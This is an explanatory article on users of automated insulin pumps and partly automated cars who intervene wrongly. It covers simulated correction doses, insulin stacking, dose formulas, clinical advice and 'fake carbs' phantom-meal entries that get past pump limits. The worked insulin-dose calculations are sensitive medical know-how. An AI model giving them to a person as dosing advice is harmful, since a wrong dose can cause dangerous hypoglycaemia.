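# When users of semi-autonomous cars and automated insulin pumps intervene at the wrong moment

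## What an out-of-context intervention is

An out-of-context intervention is an action that someone takes to avoid danger, and that is recommended in some situations but does harm in the one they are in. The problem arises with machines that share control with their users, such as automated insulin pumps and partly automated cars.

A person with type 1 diabetes eats 100 grams of carbohydrate. Two hours later, when glucose should be back in the normal range, the sensor reads above 300 mg/dL. The person follows a clinician's rule and takes nine units of insulin. But the pump's insulin is already acting on the same meal, and the combined doses lower glucose below 70 mg/dL, the threshold for hypoglycaemia.

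A driver is supervising a car that steers and brakes on its own when a truck in the next lane drifts closer. The driver takes the wheel and swerves away from the truck, which would be a sound move if that side were empty, but hits a car coming up from behind. If the driver had not intervened, the automation would have braked and stayed in its lane.

Banerjee, Maity and colleagues (2024), in *Operational Safety in Human-in-the-loop Human-in-the-plant Autonomous Systems*, simulated the insulin case. The driving case is hypothetical.

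### The four conditions

The idea comes from a passing remark in *Detection of Unknown-Unknowns in Human-in-Loop Human-in-Plant Systems* (2023), in a passage on why it is hard to design a controller around a model of its user. Maity, Banerjee and Gupta observed that users of safety-critical machines get personal, context-dependent advice on what to do and when. Endocrinologists advise insulin users, while car makers and the US National Transportation Safety Board advise drivers. But perceiving an impending hazard "can cause the human user to apply such actions out of context".

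The paper then moves on to its main subject, the detection of faults that nobody foresaw in testing, and leaves "context" undefined. Deciding whether a particular accident fits the description takes something sharper. Four conditions will do:

- The user perceived a hazard and acted because of it.
- Competent advice supports that action in some situation.
- The present situation differed from that one in a way that matters for safety.
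- The action caused a safety violation, meaning that the system left its stated safe limits because of it.

The user only has to believe there is a hazard. The drifting truck, for example, may have been about to straighten up. Users also intervene for milder reasons. Banerjee and colleagues describe them acting on either safety risks or inefficiency, and a user who sees a glucose reading of 190 mg/dL is probably more annoyed than alarmed. With insulin, the two reasons can't be cleanly separated, because a high reading is a sign of poor performance and, if it lasts, a danger.

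Advice depends on assumptions, stated or not. A rule for correction doses (insulin taken to bring down high glucose rather than to cover food) depends on the assumption that little earlier insulin is still acting. Advice to steer around an obstacle depends on there being somewhere to steer. The context differs when such an assumption fails, even if the user could not have known. In the example from Maity and colleagues, a cartridge fault held back insulin and left no signature in the pump's logs, so the user could hardly have known.

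Causation is the hardest condition to establish because it requires comparing what happened with a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened if the user had not acted and everything else had stayed the same. A low glucose reading after a correction dose proves little by itself, since glucose might have fallen anyway, for example after exercise. Likewise, a driver who swerves and crashes might have avoided a worse crash.

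A simulation makes this easy. Remove the nine-unit correction from the case that Banerjee and colleagues ran, keep the meal and the two units that the dose calculator suggested for it, and the controller alone brings glucose to its 120 mg/dL set point after about three hours. The correction caused the low. (Two units is an oddly small dose for 100 grams of carbohydrate in someone whose glucose falls only 20 mg/dL per unit, so the numbers illustrate a mechanism better than they describe a typical dinner.)

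Even here, the verdict depends on which limits are used. Maity and colleagues count any glucose level above 70 mg/dL as safe. *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) sets the safe range at 70 to 180 mg/dL. By that standard, the simulated patient was already outside the limits before touching the pump and would have stayed there a while longer without the correction. Most people would still call the low worse than a longer high, since high glucose does much of its damage over years while a severe low can cause a seizure within hours. That judgement depends on severity, which a simple count of violations would miss.

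Uzun and Yildiz (2026) use a formal version of the same comparison in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*. They simulate an F-16 whose pilot and automation both command its pitch. Alongside the actual flight, they run a copy of the pilot and aircraft without the automation, and they limit how far the actual flight may depart from the copy. To judge a human intervention, one would instead remove the human's action and leave the automation running. Either comparison is only as good as its model of whatever remains, which for a car on a public road includes what the other drivers would have done.

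A drawback of the causal condition is that it excludes interventions that are harmless only by luck. If a driver swerves into a lane without checking it and the lane happens to be empty, the swerve doesn't meet the condition, even though the driver did exactly the same thing as one who hit somebody. Accident records include only the unlucky drivers.

### How people share control with pumps and cars

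*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) follows Schmidt and Herrmann in defining an intervention as a user's activity that temporarily changes the behaviour of an automated process. The automation then resumes. A correction dose and a grab at the steering wheel both fit this definition, though they act on the machine in different ways.

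An automated insulin delivery (AID) system consists of a glucose sensor, a pump and an algorithm that adjusts the insulin every few minutes. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe who does what. The algorithm controls the background insulin with a high degree of autonomy, often while the user sleeps. The user starts the doses for meals and corrections, can overrule any suggested dose, and can suspend the automation. A clinical team prescribes and configures the system.

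*Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) describes a research system in which a phone app computes a small dose every five minutes, penalising glucose above a zone of 90–120 mg/dL by day and 100–120 mg/dL by night. For a meal, the user works out a dose with a calculator and orders it by hand. When glucose is over 150 mg/dL, the user may add a correction of at most two units, so this device would have blocked the nine units in the simulated case.

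These users step in routinely. Banerjee and colleagues had records from 20 people who each used a commercial system, Tandem's Control-IQ, for 22 weeks. On average, each person had 522 meals with a dose and took another 261 correction doses without a meal, or about 1.7 such corrections a day.

A pump wearer also has a double role, which the Arizona State group calls "human in the loop, human in the plant". In control engineering, the plant is whatever the controller acts on, which here is the user's own body. The same person reads the sensor, feels the shakiness or sweating of low blood sugar, orders the dose and absorbs it.

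SAE International, an engineering body, ranks car automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises constantly. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026) stress that the driver remains legally and morally responsible for what the car does, often with little training and little insight into how the system works. A takeover occurs when the driver resumes control, whether or not the car prompts it.

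A pump user's dose adds to the pump's own doses while the algorithm keeps running, and nobody can remove the insulin once it is delivered. By contrast, when a driver takes over a car, the driver's command largely replaces the automation's, and the driver can steer back a second later if there is time.

A test vehicle with a safety driver can look like a consumer's Level 2 car, since in both a person sits behind a wheel that turns by itself. But the safety driver is there to watch a prototype, which its developer usually hopes will one day need no supervisor, and follows an employer's instructions rather than an owner's manual. Mukherjee and colleagues cite a study by Chu and colleagues of 26 safety drivers, who braked or steered in anticipation and took over early because they had learned to expect faulty software. They compare it with 103 interviews that Nordhoff and colleagues held with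 users of Tesla's systems, where the recurring problems were overtrust and late intervention. An early takeover is therefore ordinary practice for a safety driver, and it is easy to show that some advice supports it. It is harder to determine whether the software was about to fail on that occasion.

### Why the user's input is not noise

Banerjee and colleagues write the total input to the plant as a sum:

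u = π(X) + u_ex

X is the state of the system being controlled. For a pump, this is the glucose reading and the insulin levels in the blood and tissue fluid. π(X) is the controller's output in that state, and u_ex is the human input. Uzun and Yildiz use the same sum for a pilot and an autopilot. In a full takeover, the controller's term drops out of the sum while the driver has control.

Proving such a system safe requires an assumption about u_ex. According to Banerjee and colleagues, certification is usually based on an "average user" whose meals and corrections arrive as independent random disturbances with a known distribution. Under that assumption, one can prove that after a meal raises glucose, the controller eventually brings it back into a set of safe values and keeps it there.

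Random noise, however, does not depend on the sensor reading, so it would add insulin as readily at a normal reading as at a high one. People add insulin because the reading is high, which is when the controller, working from the same reading, is adding insulin too. Independent noise would match the controller's timing only by coincidence. The next human input then depends on the result of the last one. In the simulation, the user eats 15 grams of carbohydrate in response to the low, glucose climbs past 180 mg/dL, and the user may decide on another correction. Even an accurate distribution of doses omits how they depend on the sensor reading and on the results of earlier inputs.

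Engineers could drop the probabilities and demand safety against every human input up to a certain size. This would cover people who react to what they see, but it would also cover someone who takes nine units of insulin at a normal glucose reading in the middle of the night. The pump could not counteract that dose, because it can withhold insulin but not remove it. Banerjee and colleagues use an intermediate standard, safety against the actions that a model of the user makes reasonably probable. They concede that a proof gets harder to find as the model includes more unusual behaviour.

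Modelling how a person reacts is not enough to capture an out-of-context intervention either. In Uzun and Yildiz's flight simulation, the pilot's command depends on the tracking error, the gap between the pitch the pilot wants and the aircraft's actual pitch, with one term for anticipation and another for neuromuscular delay. This pilot reacts to what happens, which is much more realistic than treating the pilot's input as noise, but the formula cannot represent someone whose response would be right in a different situation.

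### Actions that are unsafe only in some states

Hazard analysis, the engineering practice of working out in advance how a system could cause harm, has a closely related concept called the unsafe control action. In *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) divide a system's possible states into three regions: safe, hazardous, and an in-between region from which at least one action still leads back to safety. They define an action as unsafe if it puts the system into the in-between region and the system then reaches the hazardous region while the action can still have an effect. The same action may be harmless, or even necessary, in another state.

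Zhou and colleagues turn this into twelve rules for an insulin controller. Under one rule, the controller must not increase insulin when glucose is below target and falling, and insulin on board (insulin already delivered that has not finished acting) is above a threshold and rising. Increasing it then risks giving too much insulin. Under another rule, the controller must not decrease insulin when glucose is above target and rising and little insulin is on board. The researchers fit the thresholds to data from simulated runs into which they had injected faults.

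The rules apply only to the controller's commands, but insulin acts the same way whether the controller or the user orders it, so the nine-unit correction can be checked against the table too. It breaks no rule, because glucose is above target at 300 mg/dL and every rule against increasing insulin applies only below target. The dose still fits the idea behind the definition, since it leads to low glucose while it is acting. The rules don't catch this because they check the state at the moment of the command, and a correction can cause harm hours later. The test runs may not have revealed this gap because the simulated patients ate no meals.

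An out-of-context intervention is, roughly, an unsafe control action that a person takes because they perceive a danger, and for which they could cite advice that supports the same action in other situations.

### Inattention, misuse and justified overrides

That excludes many of the problems between people and automation, including those where the harm comes from a missing action. Someone who eats and forgets to enter the meal in the pump gets no meal dose, and their glucose rises. Ngabonziza and colleagues built a detector for this lapse. Similarly, a driver who has stopped watching the road doesn't see the hazard and so doesn't react to it.

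Misuse doesn't count as an out-of-context intervention either, because no adviser supports it in any context. For example, some Tesla users whom Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed knowingly bypassed the check that their hands were on the wheel. Phantom meals are harder to classify. The user enters food that nobody eats so that the pump delivers more insulin. The false entry looks like misuse, but advice recommends extra insulin for high glucose, and Maity and colleagues treat the trick as an indirect way of giving a correction dose.

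In a justified override, the machine is failing and the advice applies as written. Designers count on these overrides. Gaube and colleagues include the power to intervene in what human oversight means, and they list both the harm from doing nothing and the harm from doing the wrong thing among the factors that bear on an intervention. A justified override can still cause damage, as when a driver scrapes a barrier to avoid a head-on collision, but the collision would have been worse.

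The label "out of context" describes an action and the setting in which someone took it, and doesn't settle who is to blame. The fault may lie with the person who intervened, but it may equally lie with an adviser whose rule left out a condition, or with a manufacturer whose display hid the one fact that mattered. The simulated patient, for example, did what clinicians advise. Mukherjee and colleagues cite research showing that people blame the drivers of partly automated cars even for crashes they had little chance of preventing, so readers could easily mistake the label for another accusation against those drivers.

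## Correction doses on top of automated insulin delivery

Nine units of insulin was the wrong response to the simulated patient's glucose reading of 300 mg/dL because a lot of earlier insulin had not yet taken effect. The same dose would be right for some people with type 1 diabetes at that reading. A sensor shows roughly what the glucose level is now, but insulin already under the skin strongly affects what the level will be in two hours.

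### How long a dose keeps working

A healthy pancreas releases insulin into the bloodstream and can stop within minutes. A pump delivers insulin under the skin, and the body absorbs it slowly. *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (Templer, 2022) reports that current rapid-acting insulins start to work after 10 to 15 minutes, reach their maximum effect after 40 to 60 minutes and can last four to six hours. *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise* (Moser, Zaharieva and colleagues, 2024), a position statement from two diabetes associations, puts the peak later, typically one to two hours after a mealtime dose. By either estimate, when someone checks the sensor two hours after eating, a substantial part of the meal insulin may have yet to act.

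The sensor adds a smaller delay. It measures glucose in the fluid between cells, where levels lag behind those in the blood when glucose changes quickly. If blood glucose is falling by 3 mg/dL a minute and the sensor runs ten minutes behind, the display is 30 mg/dL too high, just when more insulin would do the most harm.

These delays make it easy to treat the same high twice. Half an hour after a correction, the insulin has been working for only 15 or 20 minutes, and the reading may hardly have moved. If the user decides the dose was too small and takes another while the first is still acting, their effects add up. This is called insulin stacking. With an automated pump, a single manual dose is enough to cause it, because the algorithm has already been adding insulin in response to the same reading.

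Once the insulin is under the skin, the pump can only stop adding more. This helps because the liver releases glucose continuously and background insulin restrains that release, so glucose gradually rises as the background insulin fades. But the pump can withhold only the insulin it would otherwise have delivered, which would have taken most of an hour to reach its full effect. Templer describes pumps that suspend delivery when they predict a low within, for example, the next 30 minutes. By then, a dose given ten minutes earlier is already in the body and has not yet peaked.

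A pump that also carried glucagon could raise glucose as well as lower it. This hormone starts to act in about five minutes. Researchers have built such systems, but Templer names the lack of a stable liquid glucagon as the main barrier to their use. In some studies, the cartridge had to be replaced as often as every eight hours. The bulky bedside machines of the 1970s could infuse sugar straight into a vein. The wearable pumps in ordinary use hold only insulin, so their users have to eat sugar instead.

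### The dose formula

Pump users and the calculators in their devices work out a dose in roughly this way:

dose = carbohydrate / carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − target) / correction factor − insulin on board

The carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and the correction factor is how far one unit lowers glucose. Suppose someone with a ratio of 10 grams per unit and a correction factor of 30 mg/dL per unit is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate at a glucose of 180 mg/dL. With a target of 120 mg/dL and one unit still active, the dose is 6 + 2 − 1 = 7 units. For a correction without food, the carbohydrate term is zero. If the result is negative, the person already has more active insulin than they need at that glucose level and should take none.

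Only the last term accounts for earlier doses. *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Treatment Adjustment to Exercise in Type 1 Diabetes*, a modelling study of people who inject their insulin, leaves the term out because its simulated injections are far enough apart. That simplification is sound for someone who injects at breakfast and corrects before lunch, but not for anyone whose pump adjusts its delivery every few minutes.

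Pump calculators subtract insulin on board, as *Clinical Evaluation of a Novel CGM-Informed Bolus Calculator* notes, but they don't all count the same insulin. Boughton, Hartnell and colleagues (2020) warn in *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* that a calculator may include only what remains of the user's previous bolus and omit everything the algorithm delivered. ("Hybrid closed-loop" is another name for these AID systems.) The omission matters most after a stretch of high glucose, when the algorithm has been delivering the most insulin.

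The formula also gives the same dose whether a glucose reading of 300 is rising or falling. Until recently, pump calculators accepted glucose only as a single number, so users who wanted to account for the trend had to adjust the dose in their heads. The doses they took often differed widely from published recommendations. Insulet's Omnipod 5 system includes a calculator, tested in *Clinical Evaluation of a Novel CGM-Informed Bolus Calculator*, that adjusts for the trend automatically.

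### The nine-unit correction in the simulation

Banerjee and colleagues began with a controller that did well when left alone. They trained it on 20,000 data points from a simulator of type 1 diabetes, and without manual inputs it kept any glucose that started between 110 and 140 mg/dL within that band. The simulated patient, at 300 mg/dL two hours after the meal, worked out the correction from the distance to the set point and a correction factor of 20:

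(300 − 120) / 20 = 9 units

The low led to rescue food, then a new high and perhaps another correction. The researchers call this cycle an "interaction runaway" and note that the violations may continue until the system has to suspend all automation.

The paper describes the patient as following clinicians' guidelines, and the guidance it mentions is that glucose should be back in the safe range two hours after a meal. A patient can tell from this that something is off, but not how much insulin to take. The nine units come from the correction term of the formula, with nothing subtracted for insulin on board.

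Subtracting the meal dose would barely have helped. The patient took only two units for the meal, so at most two were still active, and the formula would still have recommended at least seven. Yet the controller, left alone, would have brought glucose down to 120 mg/dL. By the formula's arithmetic, that fall takes nine units of active insulin, of which the meal dose could supply no more than two. The rest of the work must have come mainly from insulin that the controller delivered, which is the very insulin that some calculators leave out. (This is a rough inference, because the simulated body doesn't follow the formula exactly.)

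The unusually small meal dose implies a carbohydrate ratio of 50 grams per unit. The "typical" person in the exercise simulations has the same correction factor but a ratio of 15 grams per unit, and would take about 6.7 units for this meal. An underdosed meal would explain why glucose was so high after two hours. It also makes the patient's decision look more reasonable, because someone who has taken only two units for a large meal has good reason to think they need more.

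### The same correction after a full meal dose

The case is easier to judge with numbers that fit together. The following is an illustration, not data from a patient or a simulator.

As rules of thumb, a person's correction factor is about 1,800 divided by their total daily insulin, and their carbohydrate ratio is about 500 divided by the same total. A correction factor of 20 therefore suggests 90 units a day, which in turn suggests a carbohydrate ratio of about 5.6 grams per unit, or 18 units for a 100-gram meal. If half the daily total is background insulin, that is 45 units. A total of 90 units a day is high. *Therapy Settings Associated with Optimal Outcomes for t:slim X2 with Control-IQ Technology* (Messer and Breton, 2023) reports a median of 46.4 units a day among 20,764 users of Tandem's Control-IQ system, three quarters of whom took less than about 65.

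Two hours after the meal, the reading is 300 mg/dL and half of the meal dose, nine units, is still active. The correction due is

(300 − 120) / 20 − 9 = 0 units

The insulin already in the body is enough to bring glucose to 120 mg/dL, and the person only has to wait.

If they take nine units anyway, the pump stops the background insulin, which runs at 45 / 24, or about 1.9 units an hour. Over three hours it withholds about 5.6 units. The remaining surplus of about 3.4 units, at 20 mg/dL per unit, takes glucose about 67 mg/dL below the target, to about 53 mg/dL. This is well under the 70 mg/dL limit, even though the pump has cut insulin as much as it can.

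The result is sensitive to how long the pump has before glucose reaches its lowest point:

| Time without background insulin | Insulin withheld | Surplus | Projected lowest glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 3.75 U | 5.25 U | 15 mg/dL |
| 3 hours | 5.6 U | 3.4 U | about 53 mg/dL |
| 4 hours | 7.5 U | 1.5 U | 90 mg/dL |

With four hours, there is no low. With two, the calculated glucose is too low to be a realistic forecast, because long before that point the body releases hormones that raise blood sugar and most people feel ill enough to eat. The dose matters as much as the time. With three hours and eight units instead of nine, the person's glucose would end up just above 70 mg/dL.

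This calculation makes several simplifications, which skew the result in different directions. It treats all the food as absorbed after two hours, although a fatty meal can go on raising glucose for much longer, which would offset some of the surplus insulin. It assumes that each unit lowers glucose by 20 mg/dL at any glucose level. It also counts the full benefit of the insulin withheld in the last hour, although most of that insulin would not yet have acted, so the real low could be deeper. It leaves out any extra insulin that the algorithm added while glucose was climbing towards 300, which would also deepen the low. Finally, it assumes that half the meal dose remains, which is true if the insulin declines steadily over four hours. With a decline over six hours, two thirds would remain.

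Suppose the same person sees the same high reading four hours after the meal. On the same assumptions, the meal insulin has run out, and the formula gives nine units as the correct dose, minus whatever the algorithm has added. The reading on the screen is the same in both cases but the insulin on board is different, so a user has to check the insulin on board before acting.

### What clinicians tell users

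The American Diabetes Association's 2026 standards require everyone who starts on an AID system, and their caregivers, to be trained in operating and troubleshooting it, and the training should be repeated periodically as needed. *Use of Technology in Diabetes Treatment* (Green, 2026), a lecture for primary care doctors, reproduces this recommendation. The association gives the recommendation a grade of C, meaning that the evidence comes from weaker studies. The recommendation contains no rule about when to give a correction dose by hand.

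Boughton and colleagues, who trained users in trials and clinics in Cambridge, advise more specifically that users check how much insulin the system has delivered before adding a manual correction. When glucose is high, the algorithm increases insulin by itself, but the insulin absorbs slowly, so the reading doesn't fall at once. A user who adds a correction on top of this is "likely" to end up with low glucose, they write. This advice conflicts with the rule that the simulated patient applied, which suits people who give all their own insulin. A patient who learned that rule before getting an automated pump may never have had reason to question it.

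The advice to leave the pump alone has two exceptions, and waiting in either case could do serious harm. If high glucose comes with ketones, acids that build up in the blood when the body is short of insulin, the user should switch the pump to manual mode and take larger corrections, following the usual rules for sick days, until the ketones clear and glucose settles. If the cause seems to be a fault in the infusion set, the tube and cannula that carry insulin into the body, the user should inject the correction with a pen and replace the set, because the pump's record will include insulin that never reached the body. Moser and colleagues, writing about exercise, recommend checking the infusion site and testing for ketones when glucose is above 15 mmol/L (270 mg/dL) and there are symptoms of ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition that ketones can cause. The simulated patient's glucose, at 300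 mg/dL, was above that level.

The same duplication can occur with a late meal dose. If someone eats and forgets to dose, the algorithm detects the rise in glucose and adds insulin. A full meal dose taken an hour later then covers food that the algorithm has already partly covered. Boughton and colleagues advise users to reduce the late dose or skip it and accept higher glucose for a while.

The amount of insulin that a manual correction duplicates depends on the system. Boughton and colleagues compared four systems as they stood in 2020. Medtronic's 670G automatically adjusted only the background insulin, and users had to give corrections themselves, in doses set by the algorithm. Its successor, the 780G, gave corrections automatically once background delivery had reached its maximum. CamAPS FX, developed in Cambridge, corrected by raising the background rate more steeply, and users could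 also correct by hand. Control-IQ gave 60% of a calculated correction when it predicted that glucose would exceed 180 mg/dL within 30 minutes, and it also allowed manual corrections. A Control-IQ user who added a full correction just after an automatic one would receive about 160% of the calculated amount, unless the calculator subtracted the automatic dose.

Someone who moves from the 670G to the 780G therefore has to unlearn a habit that the older pump required. The 780G's automatic doses are substantial. *Real-world efficacy of MiniMed™780G recommended settings* followed young users of the 780G after they changed to the recommended settings (a target of 100 mg/dL and an "active insulin time" of two hours). Automatic corrections rose from 0.14 to 0.18 units per kilogram of body weight a day, or from seven units to nine for someone weighing 50 kg. Over the first part of the study, users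 entered fewer meals and took less mealtime insulin by hand.

The two-hour setting also shows why users who follow the advice to "check your insulin on board" can still get a misleading figure. Insulin can act for up to four to six hours, but a shorter setting makes some algorithms give corrections more readily. A display that applied the two hours literally would show nothing left from the 18-unit meal dose when nine units were still active. Moser and colleagues caution that the displayed figure depends on the system and the user's settings, and that it does not accurately reflect when insulin action peaks.

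### Why people correct by hand anyway

Users often have good reasons to think that the algorithm isn't doing enough. *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* (Ware, Wilinska et al., 2022) lists situations in which AID systems struggle: illness, the days before menstruation, high-fat meals, and surges of growth hormone or puberty hormones. The cause is often a safety limit on how much insulin the algorithm may deliver. Once delivery reaches the limit, glucose stays high until the user adds more insulin. Manufacturers set these limits to prevent overdoses by the algorithm, but the limits also lead people to take more doses by hand, which risks overcorrecting.

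Users also intervened because they wanted to work with the system, according to interviews that Ware and colleagues cite. They valued being able to enter information that the sensor could not detect, especially when they thought the system was not "aggressive" enough. A user with a fever, for example, has information that the algorithm lacks. Some systems have a mode for this, in which the user requests more automated insulin without ordering a fixed dose.

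Ordinary meals can also lead users to give correction doses. *Postprandial glucose management of people with insulin-treated diabetes*, a review, notes that glucose after meals may remain suboptimal on hybrid systems even when overall control improves. An occasional high two hours after eating is therefore normal for a working pump, but a user who expects to meet a two-hour target will see it as a failure.

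Pregnancy makes the mismatch larger. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, a position statement by Italian diabetes societies, cites a glucose range of 70 to 130 mg/dL and says that most current AID systems were not designed or tested for such tight control. Control-IQ's standard target range is about 113 to 160 mg/dL, according to Boughton and colleagues. A pregnant user could therefore have a reading that the algorithm treats as acceptable but her doctor considers too high, and she would have to decide what to do about it.

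How often people override their calculators is less clear. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes Among Youth With New‐Onset Type 1 Diabetes* reports on children and teenagers in their first three months with Omnipod 5. They or their parents ordered a median of 4.7 doses a day, and the median override rate was between 2% and 4%, depending on age. For a typical teenager in the study, that is about one override a week, but a quarter of the teenagers had rates of 19% or more, which at the same number of doses would be nearly one a day. Because an override can also lower a dose, these rates are only an upper limit on how often users took more than the calculator suggested. They also leave out phantom meals, since a user who enters food that nobody eats can accept the suggested dose without an override. These families had all started recently, so their training was fresh.

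### Outcomes of manual doses

The most direct evidence of harm is a single 24-hour trace of glucose and insulin from a person on an automated system. Boughton and colleagues, who published it, attribute the low in the trace to manual corrections of high glucose. It shows the sequence from the simulation in a real user. But the researchers chose it to illustrate a warning, it cannot show how often such lows happen, and they don't estimate what glucose would have done if the user had waited. Their phrase "likely to result in hypoglycemia" reflects their clinical experience more than a measured rate.

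They also mention a trial in adolescents that contradicted clinicians' expectations about who would do well. Some participants who were good with technology used the system in ways that could worsen their glucose control, while others whom staff had expected to struggle benefited because they let it run. This supports the advice to hold back, although it doesn't separate the effect of correction doses from that of other interventions.

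Bally, Thabit and colleagues (2017), in *Bolusing frequency and amount impacts glucose control during hybrid closed‐loop*, found what seems to be the opposite pattern. They reanalysed two four-week home studies of adults on the same Cambridge system, one in people with well-controlled diabetes and one in people with worse control. The well-controlled group took more manual doses (6.0 a day versus 4.7) and spent more of the daytime in range (75% versus 67%). Time below range was about the same in both groups, with medians of 2.8% and 2.4%. Across both groups, people who dosed more often tended to spend more time in range (a correlation of 0.33), but not more time below it.

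This is reassuring about manual dosing in general, but it is weak evidence about corrections, because Bally and colleagues could not separate them from meal doses, which these systems need. A person who remembers every meal will have more doses and better glucose, and may need fewer corrections as a result. The groups may also have differed in how well they counted carbohydrate or how active they were. Less reassuringly, people who took a larger share of their insulin by hand tended to spend more time below range (a correlation of 0.28), though this result fell just short of statistical significance in an analysis of only about 43 people.

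A study of this size could also miss such harm. The analysis counted 16 hours a day as daytime, so a half-hour low once a week adds less than half a percentage point to the time below range. In the well-controlled group, the middle half of participants spent between 2.0% and 4.8% of the time below range. Someone who had one bad correction a week would certainly notice it, but its effect would not stand out from that variation.

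Larger data sets on related questions tend to support giving more insulin for high glucose, at least when an algorithm controls the delivery. Messer and Breton found in Control-IQ data that stronger correction factors, which make each correction larger, were associated with more time in range. This setting affects both automatic and manual doses on Control-IQ, so the finding doesn't show whether users should add doses by hand. Clinics may also have given the stronger settings to people who were already doing well. Messer works for the pump's manufacturer.

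Advice to hold back on correction doses could do harm if people applied it to mealtime doses too. *Insulin Bolus Patterns in Newly Diagnosed Youth With Type 1 Diabetes* followed young people on a hybrid system for 48 months. They began with about 5.5 mealtime doses a day and ended with one to two fewer, and their time in range also declined. The study suggests missed doses as one reason for the decline. It doesn't show that advice about corrections caused the missed doses, but a clinician who tells a teenager to trust the pump would do well to add that meals still need a dose.

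None of these studies compares single high readings that users corrected with similar ones that they left to the algorithm, which would settle the matter. That comparison would require, for each reading, a record of all the insulin on board, including the algorithm's, and of any low in the following four to six hours. Some of these data exist. Banerjee and colleagues obtained the records of Control-IQ users who together took about 5,200 corrections without a meal. They used the records to model how people dose, and did not report how many of those corrections were followed by a low.

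## Phantom meals and pumps that deliver insulin late

Users sometimes enter a correction dose as food, so the pump doesn't record it as a correction. For example, someone whose glucose has been stuck at 250 mg/dL all evening might enter a meal of 30 grams of carbohydrate, accept the dose the pump suggests, and eat nothing. Many users call this entering "fake carbs".

### How a meal entry gets past the limits

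When an algorithm has reached its safety limit and glucose stays high, the user could take an ordinary correction dose, but the calculator subtracts insulin still active in the body and may suggest less than they want, or nothing. Medtronic's pumps leave them few other options. *Benefits and Challenges of Current Closed-Loop Technologies in Children and Young People* compares systems and reports that the 670G and 780G set the background rates and correction factor in automatic mode, and that users cannot change them. But users can enter any amount of food, and the pump cannot check the entry.

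In the earlier worked example, the formula gave a correction of zero for the person at 300 mg/dL with nine units still active. If they enter 50 grams of food, the carbohydrate term adds 50 / 5.6, or about nine units. The pump then delivers the same nine units that caused the low in that example, and records a meal.

The false entry also affects what the pump does next, at least if its algorithm keeps track of food that the body has yet to absorb. Such an algorithm forecasts glucose in roughly this way:

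forecast = current glucose + expected rise from food − expected fall from insulin on board

For this person, each gram of carbohydrate raises glucose by about 3.6 mg/dL, so the phantom meal adds 180 mg/dL to the forecast. The 18 units on board subtract 360 mg/dL, which brings the forecast to 300 + 180 − 360 = 120 mg/dL, the target. If the person had entered the nine units as a correction instead, the food term would be zero and the forecast would fall far below 70 mg/dL, so the pump would stop its background insulin at once. After the phantom meal, the pump may keep delivering background insulin until the sensor shows glucose falling below the forecast. This delay shortens the time without background insulin, and in the earlier example an hour less made the low much deeper.

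Some people deliberately enter fake carbs to change the forecast. In *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle*, an interview study of women with open-source systems, a 46-year-old user of AndroidAPS said she added a few when changes to her settings had not worked. The system counted them as food still to come and reacted "a little more aggressively".

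An algorithm can do little about the extra insulin once the pump has delivered it. All of the carbohydrate entered for a phantom meal is an overestimate, and Boughton and colleagues warn that closed-loop systems cannot make up for an excessive dose caused by overestimating carbohydrate.

Phantom meals may also have a slower effect. The 670G and 780G base their automated delivery on the total insulin delivered over the last two to six days. Someone who enters a phantom meal every evening raises that total and so, presumably, the amount the algorithm later delivers. This would help someone whose insulin needs had risen for the long term. But if a three-day fever caused the rise, the pump could still deliver too much insulin for some days after the fever ended.

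### How common it is and whether it works

Phantom meals are hard to count accurately because a pump logs them as ordinary meals. The Control-IQ records that Banerjee and colleagues used, for example, don't show how many of the logged meals the users ate.

Researchers at a hospital in Athens have designed a trial to test whether phantom meals work. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Fake Carbs Practice With AID System*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes the practice as "widely used but clinically unverified". The researchers plan to recruit 40 children and teenagers who habitually enter phantom meals on the 780G. Each participant will enter them for two weeks and go without them for two weeks, in random order, and will log false entries and any lows that follow. The main outcome is time between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and the researchers expect phantom meals not to improve it. They write that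 clinical evidence already supports this, but they cite none and call their own trial the first structured evaluation, so they are probably relying on impressions from the clinic. WhichTrial's *Fake Carbs Practice With AID System* lists the trial as still recruiting, with a June 2025 start and an expected end in December 2025.

Even with results, we would learn little from the trial about the worst outcomes. It excludes children who have recently had a severe low, whom phantom meals may have harmed most. It also sets every pump to the recommended settings for the 780G, which make the algorithm correct highs readily by itself, so a phantom meal adds less. Phantom meals might help a child more if the clinic has chosen more cautious settings, but changing those settings would probably help more.

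A safer option is to request more insulin openly. CamAPS FX has a "Boost" mode that raises the algorithm's delivery by about 35%, keeps responding to the sensor, and switches off once glucose reaches the target. Ware and colleagues compared days with and without Boost in 76 users and found nearly the same time below 70 mg/dL (3.2% and 3.3%). But they counted each day from midnight to midnight, so a low at 1 a.m. after a late-evening Boost would count towards the next day.

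### A cartridge that holds insulin back

Phantom meals are more dangerous if the pump has a fault the user doesn't know about. Maity and colleagues simulated a fault in which the insulin cartridge holds back part of a dose and releases it later, while the pump's log looks normal.

In the run with the largest blockage, the user orders 7.5 units with a meal of 20 grams. Only 1.5 units get through, but the log shows the full dose. Glucose then rises and stays up, and since nothing looks broken, the user naturally concludes that the pump isn't giving enough insulin and takes a correction dose or enters a phantom meal. The controller may be adding insulin too, because it calculates doses as if every earlier one had arrived. Ninety minutes after the meal dose, the blockage clears and the remaining six units enter the body on top of the insulin already given.

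The researchers ran five combinations of blockage and delay, each with and without a phantom meal. The first three columns below come from their settings. The fourth is an illustration that assumes the pump counts a dose down evenly over four hours from when it was ordered.

| Share of dose held back | Released after | Insulin held back | Active insulin missing from the pump's count at release |
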